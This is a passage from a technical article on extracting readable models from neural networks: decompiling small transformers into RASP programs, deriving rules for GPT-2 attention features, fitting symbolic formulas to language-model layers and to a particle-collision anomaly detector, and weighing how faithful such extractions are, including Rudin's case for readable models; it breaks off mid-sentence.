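The first line records, at every position, the number just before it, so `before` is 14 at the position of 23. If the transformer has just written 14 in its copy, the second line finds a position where `before` is 14, which is that of 23 in the original list, and retrieves 23 as the next number to write. After the 9, there are no more numbers to retrieve, so the preference for the end marker determines the output.

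The decompilation automatically found this two-step mechanism, which interpretability researchers already knew as an induction head. They had found it in language models by studying attention heads, and theorists had proposed it as the way transformers copy lists that have no repeated items.

The program also shows when this way of copying must fail. In the list 14, 23, 14, 9, two positions have 14 before them, so the second line returns a mixture of 23 and 9. For lists where numbers may repeat but no pair of neighbouring numbers does, Huang and colleagues extracted programs that use longer stretches of the list. When the transformer had to copy random strings of two symbols, where even long stretches recur, it did not learn to copy strings longer than those in training, and Huang and colleagues could not extract a program.

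### The learned tables inside the programs

Another extracted program checks brackets. The transformer reads a string of opening and closing brackets, nested at most four deep, and has to list which symbols may come next. The first of the program's four lines computes the shares of opening brackets, closing brackets and start markers in the string so far. The second turns these shares into a score for each symbol, and the last two lines pass the scores on to the output. The rules are:

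- An opening bracket may follow if (opening share − closing share) < 4 × (start marker share).
- A closing bracket may follow if the opening share exceeds the closing share.
- The string may end if the two shares are equal.

The start marker serves as a unit of measurement because it occurs only once, so its share after n symbols is 1/n. The first rule then amounts to checking that fewer than four brackets are open. All the shares shrink together as the string grows, so the rule holds for strings of any length. This explains how a transformer trained on strings of up to 50 symbols could handle 98.3% of strings with 101 to 150 symbols.

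However, these rules do not appear in the program itself. Its second line is still a learned function, and Huang and colleagues inferred the rules from its outputs for sample inputs. Most of the extracted programs contain learned functions like this. Named primitives replaced only 34% of the `select` operations, 30% of the `project` operations and 19% of the MLPs. The rest are learned matrices, simplified where possible, and small networks. The sorting program, for example, contains a table with a row and a column for each of 150 numbers, which favours the smallest number larger than the current one. A person can recognise this pattern in a heat map but would need a computer to check all 22,500 entries.

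### Which transformers yielded programs

The experiments tested a conjecture from earlier theoretical work that a transformer trained on short inputs will also handle longer ones if a short RASP program exists for the task. If transformers that generalise to longer inputs do so because they have learned such a program, it should be possible to extract it from them.

Huang and colleagues trained small transformers, with at most four layers, on 11 algorithmic tasks, such as sorting and copying, and 17 formal languages, which are sets of strings defined by a rule. The training inputs had up to 50 tokens. They considered a transformer to generalise if it was right on at least 90% of inputs with 101 to 150 tokens. For each task, the table counts the transformer that generalised best.

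| | Tasks | Generalised | Generalised and yielded a program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic tasks | 11 | 8 | 8 |
| Formal languages | 17 | 14 | 9 |

None of the six transformers that failed to generalise yielded a program. These include the transformers trained on binary addition and on parity (whether a string contains an even number of 1s). Both tasks are easy for recurrent networks, and MIPS extracted a complete adder from a recurrent network. The transformer trained on addition got only half of the inputs right, even at the training length.

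For five formal languages, the transformers handled long inputs perfectly but did not yield a program, because their behaviour depended on the exact form of the normalisation. One of these languages allows brackets nested at most three deep. Transformers for the same language with a limit of two, four or twelve did yield programs, so the failure probably comes from the way this transformer solved the task.

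Decompilation sometimes produced programs from transformers that didn't generalise and sometimes failed on ones that did. Huang and colleagues trained ten transformers, differing only in their random starting weights, for each of the eight algorithmic tasks on which a transformer had previously generalised. None of the ten trained to find the majority bit in each of three interleaved strings generalised, but two yielded programs. All ten trained to copy lists without repeated pairs generalised, but only seven yielded programs. The paper's general statement that decompilation fails for transformers that don't generalise is therefore slightly too strong.

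The test is also somewhat biased towards this result. Huang and colleagues measured the match on inputs of up to 150 tokens. A transformer that breaks down beyond 50 tokens may give erratic answers on longer inputs, which a short program would have to reproduce. To check this, they took six transformers that were nearly perfect at the training length but failed on long inputs, and compared them with their programs on short inputs only. Three could now be decompiled. For the other three, the match was close to zero as soon as constants replaced the standard deviations. So erratic answers on long inputs explain some of the failures, but other transformers solve even short inputs in a way the method can't capture.

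A transformer may contain a simple algorithm even if decompilation fails. The algorithm might depend on the normalisation or need operations that are awkward to express in D-RASP. Huang and colleagues accept that the method can miss short programs, though they think this is uncommon.

### What a 90% match leaves open

A program matches the transformer on an input only if the two agree at every position that counted in training, so the match criterion is stricter for tasks with long outputs. If the output has 50 tokens and errors are independent, matching on 90% of inputs requires agreement on about 99.8% of tokens. For tasks with a single answer, such as finding the most frequent letter, it requires agreement on only 90% of answers.

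A program can pass the agreement test without reproducing any of the transformer's mistakes. The transformer for brackets nested up to twelve deep was right on 97.4% of the longest inputs. A flawless bracket checker would agree with it on those inputs and pass easily, but would not show how the transformer fails on the other 2.6%. Studying those failures requires a separate measure of agreement on the inputs the transformer gets wrong.

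The inputs were also random samples, which may leave out difficult cases. One of the formal languages requires remembering a symbol across an arbitrarily long stretch of irrelevant ones. Other researchers have found that transformers struggle with this, but here the transformer scored 100%. Huang and colleagues suspect that their test included too few hard examples. Fidelity measured on the same kind of sample could be too high for the same reason.

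Even if a program's output matched a transformer's on every input, the two could be using different algorithms. Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, use the task of deciding whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. They wrote six RASP algorithms for it, four that sort the list and two that look for duplicates by counting, and built 100 transformers for each. All 600 were right at least 96% of the time, so it is hard to tell from a transformer's answers which algorithm it uses.

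The transformers' internal vectors did distinguish the sorting algorithms from the counting algorithms. Sun and Toneva measured how well a linear map could convert one transformer's vectors into another's, and used this to score how interchangeable two groups of transformers are. A score near 1 means the groups are indistinguishable by this measure. The sorting algorithms scored 0.43 on average when compared with one another, but only 0.01 when compared with the counting algorithms.

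D-RASP programs have better support than a program fitted to answers alone, because they start from the transformer's own weights and pruning mostly removes parts. But pruning also trains new constants and refits the MLPs. Because it aims to keep only a small set of parts sufficient for the behaviour, it may also remove a second mechanism that does the same job in the transformer.

### Rules for attention heads in GPT-2

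Huang and colleagues did not apply their method to language models. They think a whole language model is unlikely to be expressible as a simple RASP program, because its training data are so varied, but that it might contain short programs for particular tasks. One reason to expect such programs is that real language models have induction heads, which work like the copying program.

Researchers can avoid some of the difficulty of studying a large model by studying a small one that works the same way. Sun and Toneva compared language models from the GPT-2 and Pythia families on completing sentences such as "John and Mary went to the store, and John gave the drink to". Models were far more interchangeable within a family (average scores of 0.73 and 0.92) than between families (0.13). If a model with 160 million parameters uses the same algorithm as one with 2.8 billion, a program extracted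 from the small model would also describe the large one on this task. The comparison can be made without knowing the algorithm, so extracting the program remains a separate step.

Friedman, Bhaskar and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting Rule-based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers*, extracted rules from the attention heads of GPT-2 small, a language model from 2019. They first trained sparse autoencoders, auxiliary networks that break a vector down into a few items from a large dictionary of features. A feature often responds to something recognisable, such as the names of cities. Researchers usually interpret a feature by reading the texts that activate it most strongly and guessing what they have in common. Friedman and colleagues instead calculated from the model's weights which combinations of earlier and current tokens activate it. They describe three kinds of rule:

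- A skip-gram rule activates a feature when one token appears somewhere before another. One feature in the first layer responds to "then" if "If" came earlier. In a similar way, a Canadian city followed later by "speaks" could make "English" more likely as the next word.
- An absence rule suppresses a feature. If the city is Montreal, "English" becomes less likely.
- A counting rule arises when rules of the first two kinds compete. The outcome depends on which pattern occurs more often in the text.

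Absence rules are hard to find by reading examples, because texts that activate a feature do not show what would have suppressed it. They are also common. Friedman and colleagues say in one passage that over a quarter of first-layer features have an absence rule, and in another that over a third do.

About 100 skip-gram rules were enough to describe most features well. The fit was worse in later layers, where features needed more rules. The test was fairly easy, since the rules only had to distinguish the 100 texts that activated a feature most strongly from 100 texts that didn't activate it at all. They did not have to predict how strongly a feature activates or identify texts that activate it weakly. False positives would also be a bigger problem in ordinary text, where a given feature is mostly inactive, than in a sample where half the texts activate it.

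Each rule is readable, but there are very many of them. GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads, and Friedman and colleagues sampled 100 features from each. At 100 rules per feature, this sample alone produces 1.44 million rules. The rules also refer to other features. In the first layer these correspond to individual tokens, but in later layers they are understood only through examples.

### Formulas in place of language-model layers

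Tan and colleagues used SymTorch to replace MLPs in the language model Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct with formulas, mainly to make the model faster. The model has 1.5 billion parameters and 28 layers. Each MLP takes in 1,536 numbers and puts out 1,536, which is far too many for symbolic regression. So they reduced the input to 32 numbers and the output to 8 using principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which data vary most. They then fitted one formula to each of the 8 outputs.

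Tan and colleagues measured quality by perplexity, which indicates how uncertain the model is about the next token. A perplexity of 10 corresponds to choosing among ten equally likely tokens. The unmodified model scored 10.79 on the test text. The researchers ranked the layers by how much perplexity rose when formulas replaced each layer alone, then replaced the least sensitive layers first. The table gives the rise in perplexity for three interventions and the speedup from the formulas.

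| Layers changed | Formulas | Reduced dimensions only | MLP skipped | Gain in speed with formulas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.444 | 0.451 | 0.565 | 2.4% |
| 3 | 1.651 | 1.653 | 2.249 | 7.4% |
| 5 | 3.415 | 4.274 | 4.555 | 12.6% |
| 7 | 6.375 | 10.059 | 9.262 | 18.7% |

For up to three layers, reducing the dimensions while keeping the original MLP lowers performance about as much as using the formulas. Tan and colleagues conclude that the reduction causes most of the drop and the formulas add little to it. With more layers, the formulas perform better than the reduction alone, which is odd because they are supposed to approximate the reduced MLP.

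Skipping the least sensitive MLP raises perplexity by 0.565 and replacing it with formulas raises it by 0.444, so the formulas recover about a fifth of what the MLP contributes. When seven layers are replaced, they recover about a third. Reducing 1,536 outputs to eight discards so much that the formulas themselves may add little error. The replaced layers are also the ones that matter least. Formulas for the model's second layer, which was not among them, raised perplexity by almost 2,000.

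Tan and colleagues report that the models with one to seven replaced layers lie on the Pareto front of speed and perplexity among open models of similar size. This does not hold in their own measurements for five or more layers. With five layers replaced, the model has a perplexity of 14.21, the same as Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, but processes about 5,300 tokens per second, compared with about 6,050 for Llama. With six or seven layers replaced, it is slower than Llama and has worse perplexity. Comparisons of perplexity between model families are rough because each family divides text into tokens differently.

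These formulas are not readable in any useful sense. Each can use up to 32 variables, and each variable is a weighted sum of 1,536 activations with no known meaning. A formula helps a reader only if its variables mean something, as distances and masses did in the graph networks. The two reductions involve about 61,000 weights per layer, so the replacement, like the original MLP, consists mostly of learned numbers. Tan and colleagues print none of these formulas and present the experiment as a way to save time and memory.

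### Formulas for a language model's arithmetic

In another experiment, Tan and colleagues used variables that do have a meaning. They asked Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct to add and multiply three-digit numbers, convert Celsius to Fahrenheit, and count the 1s in six-digit binary strings. They then treated the whole model as one function and used PySR to search for a formula that gives the model's answer from the numbers in the question.

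For every task except counting, the correct formula was among the candidates on the Pareto front, but the usual score selected a longer one. For the product of x₀ and x₁, it selected

x₀x₁ + x₁ / (1.66 − 31.3 sin x₀)

The first term is the correct product, and Tan and colleagues interpret the second as a systematic error in the model's arithmetic. This is hard to believe because the sine's argument is in radians, so its value changes sharply from one whole number to the next. According to the formula, the model's answer is 165 too low for 484 × 726, 26 too low for 485 × 726, and 219 too high for 487 × 726. More likely, the model makes scattered errors and PySR found an oscillating function that passes near some of them, as seems to have happened with the orbit transformer. The formula for addition also contains a sine.

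Some of the errors might come from the text-matching routine that Tan and colleagues used to pick out the final number, since the model often added explanations to its answers. The formulas therefore describe the model and this routine together. Tan and colleagues don't report each formula's error, so readers cannot judge how closely any of the formulas follows the answers. The model is also very small, and its arithmetic is a poor guide to that of current language models.

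The formula for counting contains only the first four of the six digits, so the last two don't affect its result. Tan and colleagues suggest that counting was difficult because transformers in general can't count exactly in inputs of arbitrary length. But this theoretical limit doesn't explain errors on strings of six digits. Unlike the formula, a list of the model's answers for all 64 such strings would describe its behaviour exactly.

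## What is lost between the network and the extracted version

For a task with only 64 possible inputs, a complete list of a network's outputs loses nothing. Most networks accept far too many inputs for such a list, so researchers check an extracted model on a sample and report one or two scores. These scores rarely measure the same thing across studies, and they miss some kinds of loss entirely.

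### The cases side by side

The table compares eight earlier extractions and adds a new one. *Distillation of a Normalising Flow into a Compact Symbolic Expression* (Bollhalder, Canelli and colleagues, 2026) extracted a formula from a network that picks out unusual particle collisions.

| Case | Extracted model | What the score compares | Score | Inputs tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dark-matter halos | Formula with 7 constants | Predictions with true densities | Error 0.081 (network 0.063) | Also new: on denser halos, 0.089 (network 0.142) |
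| Solar system | Newton's law | Predictions with true orbits | Closer than the network | Same bodies, later years |
| Pong | Tree with 769 nodes | Points won | 21 of 21 | Same game |
| Drones | Trees with about 1,800 internal nodes | Actions with the network's actions | 97.9% | Same simulation |
| Car racing | Program with one branch | Lap times | 2:39 (network 1:50) | Also new: four unseen tracks, where only the program finished |
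| Random formal languages | Automata with 10 or 11 states | Answers with the network's answers | At least 99.8% on average | Strings of up to 1,000 symbols |
| Binary addition | Short Python program | Answers with correct sums | 100% (network 100%) | Ten-bit numbers, as in training |
| Most frequent letter | Program with 3 lines | Answers with the transformer's answers | At least 90% | Also new: up to three times the training length |
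| Particle collisions | Formula with 577 operations | Selected collisions with the network's selection | 56% to 75% | Ordinary collisions; other scores also cover four new signals |

Only four of the nine scores measure fidelity to the network. The other five compare the extracted model with the truth or with a reward, so they show how well it performs the task but not whether it does so the way the network does.

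Even the fidelity scores are not comparable, because the drone score counts matches on single actions, while Huang and colleagues count a transformer's output as a match only if every position agrees. If the disagreements are independent, a drone tree that matches its network on 97.9% of single actions would match it on all of 50 steps only about 35% of the time (0.979⁵⁰ ≈ 0.35). Chang, Dahlin and colleagues (2023), in *Exact and Cost-Effective Automated Transformation of Neural Network Controllers to Decision Tree*, call finding good measures of approximation quality an open problem.

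An extraction can lose four things:

- Precision on ordinary inputs. This is the easiest loss to measure. For policies, even small errors matter because they compound.
- Agreement out of distribution. On the dense halos, the formula did not reproduce the network's failure. That made it a better predictor but hid a weakness of the network.
- Rare behaviour, which a random sample may not contain.
- The mechanism. The extracted model may produce the same outputs through a different computation.

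### One exception in a million inputs

Suppose a network follows a formula everywhere except on one input in a million. A single random test misses the exceptions with a probability of 1 − 10⁻⁶. The probability that 100,000 independent tests all miss them is

(1 − 10⁻⁶)^100,000 ≈ e^(−0.1) ≈ 0.90

Suppose an extracted program disagrees with the original network on one input in a million. About nine out of ten tests on 100,000 random inputs would find no disagreements and report a fidelity of exactly 100%. But in a system that handles ten million inputs a day, the program's output would differ from the network's about ten times a day.

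If a network and its extracted version disagree on one input in a million, researchers need about three million random tests for a 95% chance of finding at least one disagreement, because e^(−3) ≈ 0.05. If they run 100,000 tests and find no disagreement, they can conclude with 95% confidence only that the disagreement rate is below about 3 in 100,000, which is 30 times the actual rate.

These figures hold only if the tests come from the same distribution as the inputs in use. If the exceptions lie in a region that the test generator never reaches, more tests won't find them. This also limits how much a high fidelity score can support a safety claim.

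A deliberate search can do much better than random tests at finding errors. The network for email addresses had classified 42,000 strings correctly, but Weiss and colleagues found an error within seconds by comparing it with a rough automaton. Another remedy is to give rare inputs more weight when fitting the extracted model, as VIPER does with critical states. Bollhalder and colleagues did something similar and also measured how much rare behaviour their formula preserved.

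### A formula for unusual particle collisions

The Large Hadron Collider at CERN produces about 40 million collisions per second, far more than its detectors can record. A first filter has a few microseconds to select which ones to keep. Such filters usually look for the signatures of particular particles. An anomaly detector instead learns what ordinary collisions look like and keeps those that look different, so it might detect a particle nobody has predicted.

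The teacher was a normalising flow, a type of network that calculates how probable each input is. It had 2.6 million parameters and was trained on 2.8 million simulated ordinary collisions. Each collision was described by 57 numbers, such as the momentum and direction of each electron.

Bollhalder and colleagues extracted the formula with *SymbolNet*, a method that Tsoi, Loncar and colleagues (2024) developed for problems with many inputs. It trains a network whose units compute functions such as squares, products and hyperbolic tangents, and simplifies the network during training. Each weight has an adjustable threshold and is treated as zero unless its magnitude exceeds that threshold. Similar thresholds remove whole inputs or replace a function with its argument. Researchers can then write out the remaining network as a formula. Tsoi and colleagues demonstrated the method on image data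 with up to 3,072 inputs, whereas most work on symbolic regression had used fewer than about ten.

For the collisions, the formula had to reproduce the teacher's ranking on a logarithmic scale. A collision that the teacher ranks as more unusual than 99.9% of ordinary ones has a score of 3, and one above 99.999% has a score of 5. Collisions with high scores are rare, so they would have little effect on an ordinary fit. Bollhalder and colleagues therefore multiplied a collision's weight by ten for each point of score between 3 and 5, which offsets the rarity.

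The final formula uses 30 of the 57 inputs and 577 operations. It lost nothing by the usual measure, the AUC, which is the probability that a detector scores a random collision involving a new particle as more unusual than a random ordinary one. On four hypothetical signals absent from training, the teacher's AUC ranged from 74.0% to 90.8% and the formula's from 74.5% to 90.9%. The formula was slightly ahead on all four, but by less than the variation between training runs.

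Agreement on individual collisions was much lower. Bollhalder and colleagues selected the same share of ordinary collisions with the teacher and with the formula, then counted how many collisions were in both selections.

| Share selected | Teacher's choices also selected by the formula |
|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 75% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 58% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 56% |

These are averages over repeated trainings, whose results varied by 8 to 11 percentage points, and each comparison in the last row uses fewer than 30 collisions. All three figures are far above chance, but the formula misses more than 40% of the ordinary collisions that the teacher scores as most unusual.

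This may not matter to the physicists, because the formula detects the simulated new particles about as well as the teacher does. But the formula describes the teacher least reliably where the detector makes its decisions.

Bollhalder and colleagues also measured how agreement depends on size by training formulas at six size limits. Agreement stopped improving at about 500 operations for the two larger shares and at about 600 for the most unusual collisions. They set the limit at 626 operations. Larger formulas did not agree with the teacher any better, so formula length alone does not explain the remaining disagreement, which could come from the training procedure or the choice of functions.

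An average also hid a loss in the hardware version. Bollhalder and colleagues rounded the formula's numbers to run it on a chip. When they used too few bits for the whole-number part, the formula detected fewer of the new particles at strict thresholds, but the AUC stayed the same.

Hardly anyone could follow the formula as a whole, because it defines 19 intermediate quantities and nests them inside further functions. The paper presents it as transparent because anyone can inspect its inputs and operations, and inspecting them does show that it relies mainly on momenta. Its clearest advantage is that it takes about 43 nanoseconds to compute and needs about a quarter of the logic elements of an equally accurate small network.

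### Exact conversion to a decision tree

We can convert many networks into decision trees without approximation. A ReLU is a unit that outputs its input if it is positive and 0 otherwise. Once we know which ReLUs in a network are on, the rest of the calculation is linear. The tree therefore tests whether each ReLU is on and has a linear formula at every leaf.

A network with one input and two ReLUs can compute ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 1). An equivalent decision tree first tests whether x is above 0 and, if it is, whether x is above 1. Its three leaves hold the formulas 0, x and 1. The fourth combination, with the first ReLU off and the second on, is impossible because x cannot be both below 0 and above 1.

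*Unwrapping All ReLU Networks* (2023) proves that every feedforward ReLU network has a decision tree that gives the same output for every input, including rare exceptions and unfamiliar inputs. But the tree can be very large, because n ReLUs have up to 2ⁿ combinations of on and off. In *Oblique Decision Trees from Derivatives of ReLU Networks*, Lee and Jaakkola (2019) designed networks in which M neurons are enough to represent a tree with 2^M leaves, so 30 neurons can represent a tree with about a billion leaves.

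However, Chang and colleagues prove that their trees grow only polynomially with the width of the widest hidden layer. The two results are compatible because many combinations are impossible when there are few inputs. With two inputs, each ReLU in the first layer draws a line through the plane. A hundred lines divide the plane into at most 5,051 regions, far fewer than 2¹⁰⁰. With ten inputs, a hundred ReLUs can create about 19 trillion regions, and later layers divide these further. Polynomial growth in width is therefore useful mainly for networks with few inputs and few layers.

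Chang and colleagues tested their conversion on two small control tasks, one where a car has to climb a hill (two inputs) and cart-pole (four inputs). A verification program ran up to 21 times faster on the tree than on the network for the car task, and twice as fast for cart-pole. They propose using the tree for verification while the network continues to control the system.

The exact tree computes the same function as the network, but it is not readable, even when it is small enough to store. Each test compares a weighted sum of the inputs with a threshold, and the weights come straight from the network, so whatever made the network hard to read carries over to the tree.

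### Why the best formula is hard to find

Most researchers prefer to keep the extracted model short and accept some error, but there may be no efficient way to find the best short model. Virgolin and Pissis (2022), in *Symbolic Regression is NP-hard*, proved that this problem is NP-hard for formulas by showing that a fast method for symbolic regression would also quickly solve a number puzzle known to be NP-hard.

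The puzzle is whether some given numbers can add up to a target if each may appear any number of times. Can we make 43 from 6, 9 and 20, for instance? To turn this into symbolic regression, take a single data point with x₁ = 6, x₂ = 9, x₃ = 20 and y = 43, and allow only addition. Every possible formula then has the form

m₁x₁ + m₂x₂ + m₃x₃

where m₁, m₂ and m₃ are whole numbers. A formula with zero error exists only if the puzzle has a solution. For 43 it has none, but for 44 the solution is 6 + 6 + 6 + 6 + 20.

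Virgolin and Pissis extend the proof to searches that can also add an arbitrary constant. A second data point, where all inputs and the output are 0, forces that constant to be 0.

The proof concerns the best possible fit to a fixed set of data, with no penalty for long formulas and no test on new inputs. It therefore doesn't directly show how hard it is to find a readable formula or one that generalises. The examples in the proof would also be easy in a typical extraction. If the search could multiply by constants, (43/6)x₁ would fit both data points. If a network computed the sum above, a researcher could run it on the input (1, 0, 0) and read off m₁.

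*Prove Symbolic Regression is NP-hard by Symbol Graph* (2024) objects that these sums are too simple to represent real symbolic regression. It gives a second proof, based on a graph problem and meant to cover nested expressions such as sin(x² + 2x³).

NP-hardness describes the worst case, so a search can still succeed on a particular problem, as PySR did with Newton's law. But a failed search doesn't rule out a good short formula, and a successful one may have missed a better formula.

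### When a short extraction is feasible

Boix-Adserà (2024), in *Towards a theory of model distillation*, asks when extraction is possible in a reasonable time. He defines the task by a source model f, a class of simpler models, and random inputs from some distribution. The aim is to find a simpler model g such that

P(g(x) ≠ f(x)) ≤ ε

with a probability of at least 1 − δ. In other words, the fidelity on that distribution should be at least 1 − ε. Ordinary learning has the same aim but starts only with labelled examples. Here the researcher has the whole network and can run it on new inputs or look at its weights.

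Being able to run the network on chosen inputs can greatly reduce the work of extraction. Suppose a network has 100 yes-or-no inputs but its output depends on only five of them. Finding these five from noisy examples probably takes on the order of 100⁵ steps, or ten billion. If we can run the network, we can take two inputs that give different outputs and change half of the differing bits in one to match the other. The new input's output must differ from that of one of the original two, so we keep that pair and repeat. After about seven runs, only one differing bit is left, and it must be one of the five. Once we have all five, a table with 2⁵ = 32 rows describes the network completely.

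Decision trees are harder to extract, because finding a small tree is NP-hard even if the researcher can run the network on any input. Boix-Adserà gets around this with an assumption about the network's internal activations. Every partial path through the tree is a combination of conditions, such as "input 3 is on and input 17 is off". He assumes that, for each such combination, some weighted sum of the activations, with weights that are not too large, equals 1 when the combination holds and 0 otherwise.

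1. Start with the single conditions, such as "input 3 is on".
2. Train a linear probe for each and discard those that the activations don't represent well.
3. Extend each remaining combination by one more condition and return to step 2, until the combinations are as long as the tree is deep.
4. Assemble the remaining combinations into the tree that agrees best with the network.

The activations can represent only a limited number of combinations with small weights, so the list of candidates stays manageable. If all inputs are equally likely, the running time grows only polynomially with the size of the tree and the other quantities involved. For other distributions, it can grow exponentially with the tree's depth.

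Boix-Adserà tested the algorithm on networks that had learned random trees of depth two to five with 100 inputs. For the deepest trees, the most thorough search tested only 0.02% of the possible combinations. Four of the five trees it extracted were correct on practically all inputs, and the fifth on 97%. When the search kept only ten combinations at each level, the extracted trees were correct on 69% to 81% of inputs.

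The experiment shows that the assumption can hold in trained networks. But the training data came from small trees, so the researcher knew a small tree existed. The theorem does not determine whether a network trained on a practical task computes a function that a small tree can represent. The large trees needed for simulated robots suggest that many such networks don't, and Boix-Adserà agrees that networks can learn functions that no small tree represents. He hopes similar algorithms will work for richer kinds of models.

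He also calculates how many sample inputs extraction needs. If the simpler class can match every source model as closely as desired, the number is of the order of

ln(1/δ) / ε

however complicated the models are. For ε = 10⁻⁶ and δ = 0.05, this is about three million, the same as in the testing example. The formula counts only samples and ignores computing time, which may be enormous. If no simpler model matches the network closely, as for most of the trees extracted from policies, finding the best one can take far more samples. For some classes of models, no finite number is enough.

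### Several formulas and several mechanisms

An equation that fits the data perfectly may not be the only one that does. Between −0.5 and 0.5, sin x and x − x³/6 differ by less than 0.0003, so a small amount of noise makes them indistinguishable. At x = 3, the first is about 0.14 and the second is −1.5. If the sample contains only small values of x, the choice between them depends on how the search is set up, such as whether the user has allowed sines. More data from the same range would help only if they were precise enough, but running the network once at x = 3 would probably settle the choice.

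Testing outputs cannot distinguish between networks that compute the same function in different ways. For example, 4ab and (a + b)² − (a − b)² are equal for all numbers, but a network that multiplies a and b directly works differently from one that adds, subtracts and squares. If symbolic regression returns 4ab for both networks, it describes their outputs correctly but is wrong about how the second one computes them.

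Researchers often try to explain a network by isolating the parts responsible for a behaviour, called a circuit, and describing the algorithm that the circuit carries out. Sun and Toneva cite a 2025 finding by Méloux and colleagues that one algorithm can fit several circuits and one circuit can fit several algorithms. This makes the ambiguity more serious, because looking inside the network does not automatically produce a unique explanation.

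In response, Sun and Toneva ask only whether two networks use the same algorithm, whatever it is. Their test distinguished transformers that sort a list from transformers that count its items.

1. Find the parts of each network that don't affect its behaviour on the task. Change or remove some of them to create variants that should still use the same algorithm.
2. Take a network, one of its variants and a network from the other group. Measure how well a linear map converts the first network's internal vectors into those of the variant and into those of the other network.
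3. Record whether the variant is closer. Do the same starting from the other network, and repeat the whole procedure many times.

The score is 1 when the variant is closer about half the time, as expected if both groups use the same algorithm, and 0 when it is always closer. The average score between different sorting algorithms was 0.43, which means the variant was closer in about 79% of comparisons. The score for sorting against counting was 0.01, so it was closer in more than 99%.

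Scores in the middle are hard to interpret. Sun and Toneva also compared how GPT-2 predicts the next word with how it identifies parts of speech, and got 0.48. These are quite different tasks, yet the score is higher than the one between two ways of sorting. It was higher still for predicting closing brackets and end-of-sentence punctuation, which depend more on grammar. This pattern makes sense, but a score of 0.48 doesn't establish that a program extracted for one task would describe the other.

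The test could still help check extracted programs. A researcher could compile an extracted RASP program into a transformer and use the test to compare it with the original network. A low score would be evidence that the program produces the same outputs with a different algorithm. A high score would be weaker evidence that the two share an algorithm, because the test compares internal vectors only through linear maps.

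### A better model or a better record

Extraction can serve two aims that pull in different directions. A scientist wants the formula to be true, while someone investigating the network wants it to include the network's mistakes. For tasks with right and wrong answers, a simple inequality connects the two:

fidelity ≤ 1 − |accuracy of the extracted model − accuracy of the network|

The network and the extracted formula disagree whenever one is right and the other is wrong. If the network is right on 90% of inputs and the formula on 97%, they disagree on at least 7%, so the formula's fidelity, the share of inputs on which it agrees with the network, is at most 93%. This maximum falls as the formula's accuracy rises further above the network's.

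The same conflict arises in methods that optimise reward. VIPER's weights allow a small tree to ignore the network's choices wherever all actions are about equally good. This is sensible if the tree has to win games, but it may mislead someone who wants to know why the network moved left. Liu and colleagues report that in one StarCraft II battle, VIPER's explanations were consistent with the network only about 40% of the time.

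Their own method measures whether two policies take the same actions, so it does not recover the mechanism either. They assume that two policies are equivalent if they behave the same way over many trials, but concede that different processes can produce the same results.

In several of the scientific cases, the researchers deliberately made changes that did not come from the network. Cranmer and colleagues refitted their constants to the data, Lemos and colleagues re-estimated the masses, and Shao and colleagues rewrote two formulas for reasons of symmetry. These changes are good scientific practice, but the final formula no longer represents what the network learned.

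Researchers can pursue both aims by keeping two versions, one fitted to the network and one corrected with the data. For the solar system, comparing the network's masses with the refitted ones would show which bodies' masses the network had learned incorrectly.

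## Training a readable model from the start instead

If a good readable model can be extracted from a network, the network may not have been necessary. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that black boxes are usually unnecessary for decisions such as bail, parole and medical treatment. She recommends training a readable model directly wherever one performs as well as a black box, and she had not yet come across a high-stakes application that needed a black box.

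### Unfaithful or redundant

Rudin's main argument concerns explanations, which she defines as separate models that reproduce most of a black box's behaviour. If an explanation matched the black box on every input, it could replace it. One that matches less often misrepresents the black box on some inputs. With 90% agreement, it is wrong on one input in ten, and a judge or a doctor can't tell which.

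An explanation that agrees almost perfectly with a model's predictions can still mislead, because it may use different inputs from the model. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a commercial score for the risk that a person will commit another crime, which US courts use in bail and parole decisions. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model to COMPAS, found that the linear model depended on race, and accused COMPAS of depending on race too. Rudin objects that age and criminal history correlate with race in these data. The linear model may therefore use race to approximate COMPAS's nonlinear dependence on age.

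She also objects to complicated models on practical grounds, because more inputs create more chances for data-entry errors. COMPAS requires more than 130 pieces of information about a person. If clerks enter each one wrongly 1% of the time, about 73% of forms will contain at least one error (1 − 0.99¹³⁰). With only three pieces of information, about 3% would.

This argument is convincing when the black box makes the decisions and the second model only explains them. It is weaker when the goal of extraction is to obtain a readable model. Making the network redundant is then a success, as when Lemos and colleagues extracted the formula for gravity and no longer needed their network to predict orbits.

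The same function can have a readable form and an unreadable one. The network that adds binary numbers is unreadable as a set of weights, but the Python program extracted from it is a few lines long and gives the same output on every tested input. This counts against Rudin's further claim that a black box with a perfectly faithful explanation would itself have been interpretable.

Whether imperfect fidelity matters depends on the purpose. A person awaiting a bail decision needs a correct explanation of that decision. A researcher looking for faults can use a rough copy to generate suspicious inputs and then run the network on them, as Weiss and colleagues did with their email network.

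### Three rules against COMPAS

To show that readable models can perform well, Rudin presents a model from CORELS, a program that learns lists of if-then rules. It predicts whether a person will be arrested within two years of release:

```
if age is 18 to 20 and sex is male:              predict arrest
else if age is 21 to 23 and 2 or 3 prior offences: predict arrest
else if more than 3 prior offences:              predict arrest
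else:                                            predict no arrest
```

On data from Broward County in Florida, this list had error rates similar to those of COMPAS. It is also easy to criticise, because anyone can see that it predicts an arrest for every 20-year-old man, even one with a single offence, and that the prediction changes when he turns 21.

However, COMPAS is not a neural network. Rudin points out that experts designed it by hand and that its documentation suggests it would be readable if the company published it. The comparison shows that a secret formula was unnecessary, but not whether a rule list can match a network.

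Her experience predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid is more relevant. The learning algorithms she and her colleagues tried differed by at most 1% in performance on a fixed data set. Being able to read the models helped much more than changing the algorithm, because it exposed errors in the data and false assumptions about how the data came about. Their most accurate models had only a few inputs, which they had constructed over many rounds of correction.

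Rudin limits her claim about equal accuracy mainly to data in which each input already means something, such as a person's age or the age of a cable. For images, she argues only that some forms of interpretability are possible without losing accuracy.

### The search problem

The main reply to Rudin is that a good readable model may exist but be too hard to find without a network to guide the search. She partly agrees. Requiring a model to be short makes the optimisation problem harder, and she calls the computational hurdle formidable even for structured data. A network, by contrast, can learn by gradient descent.

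CORELS minimises

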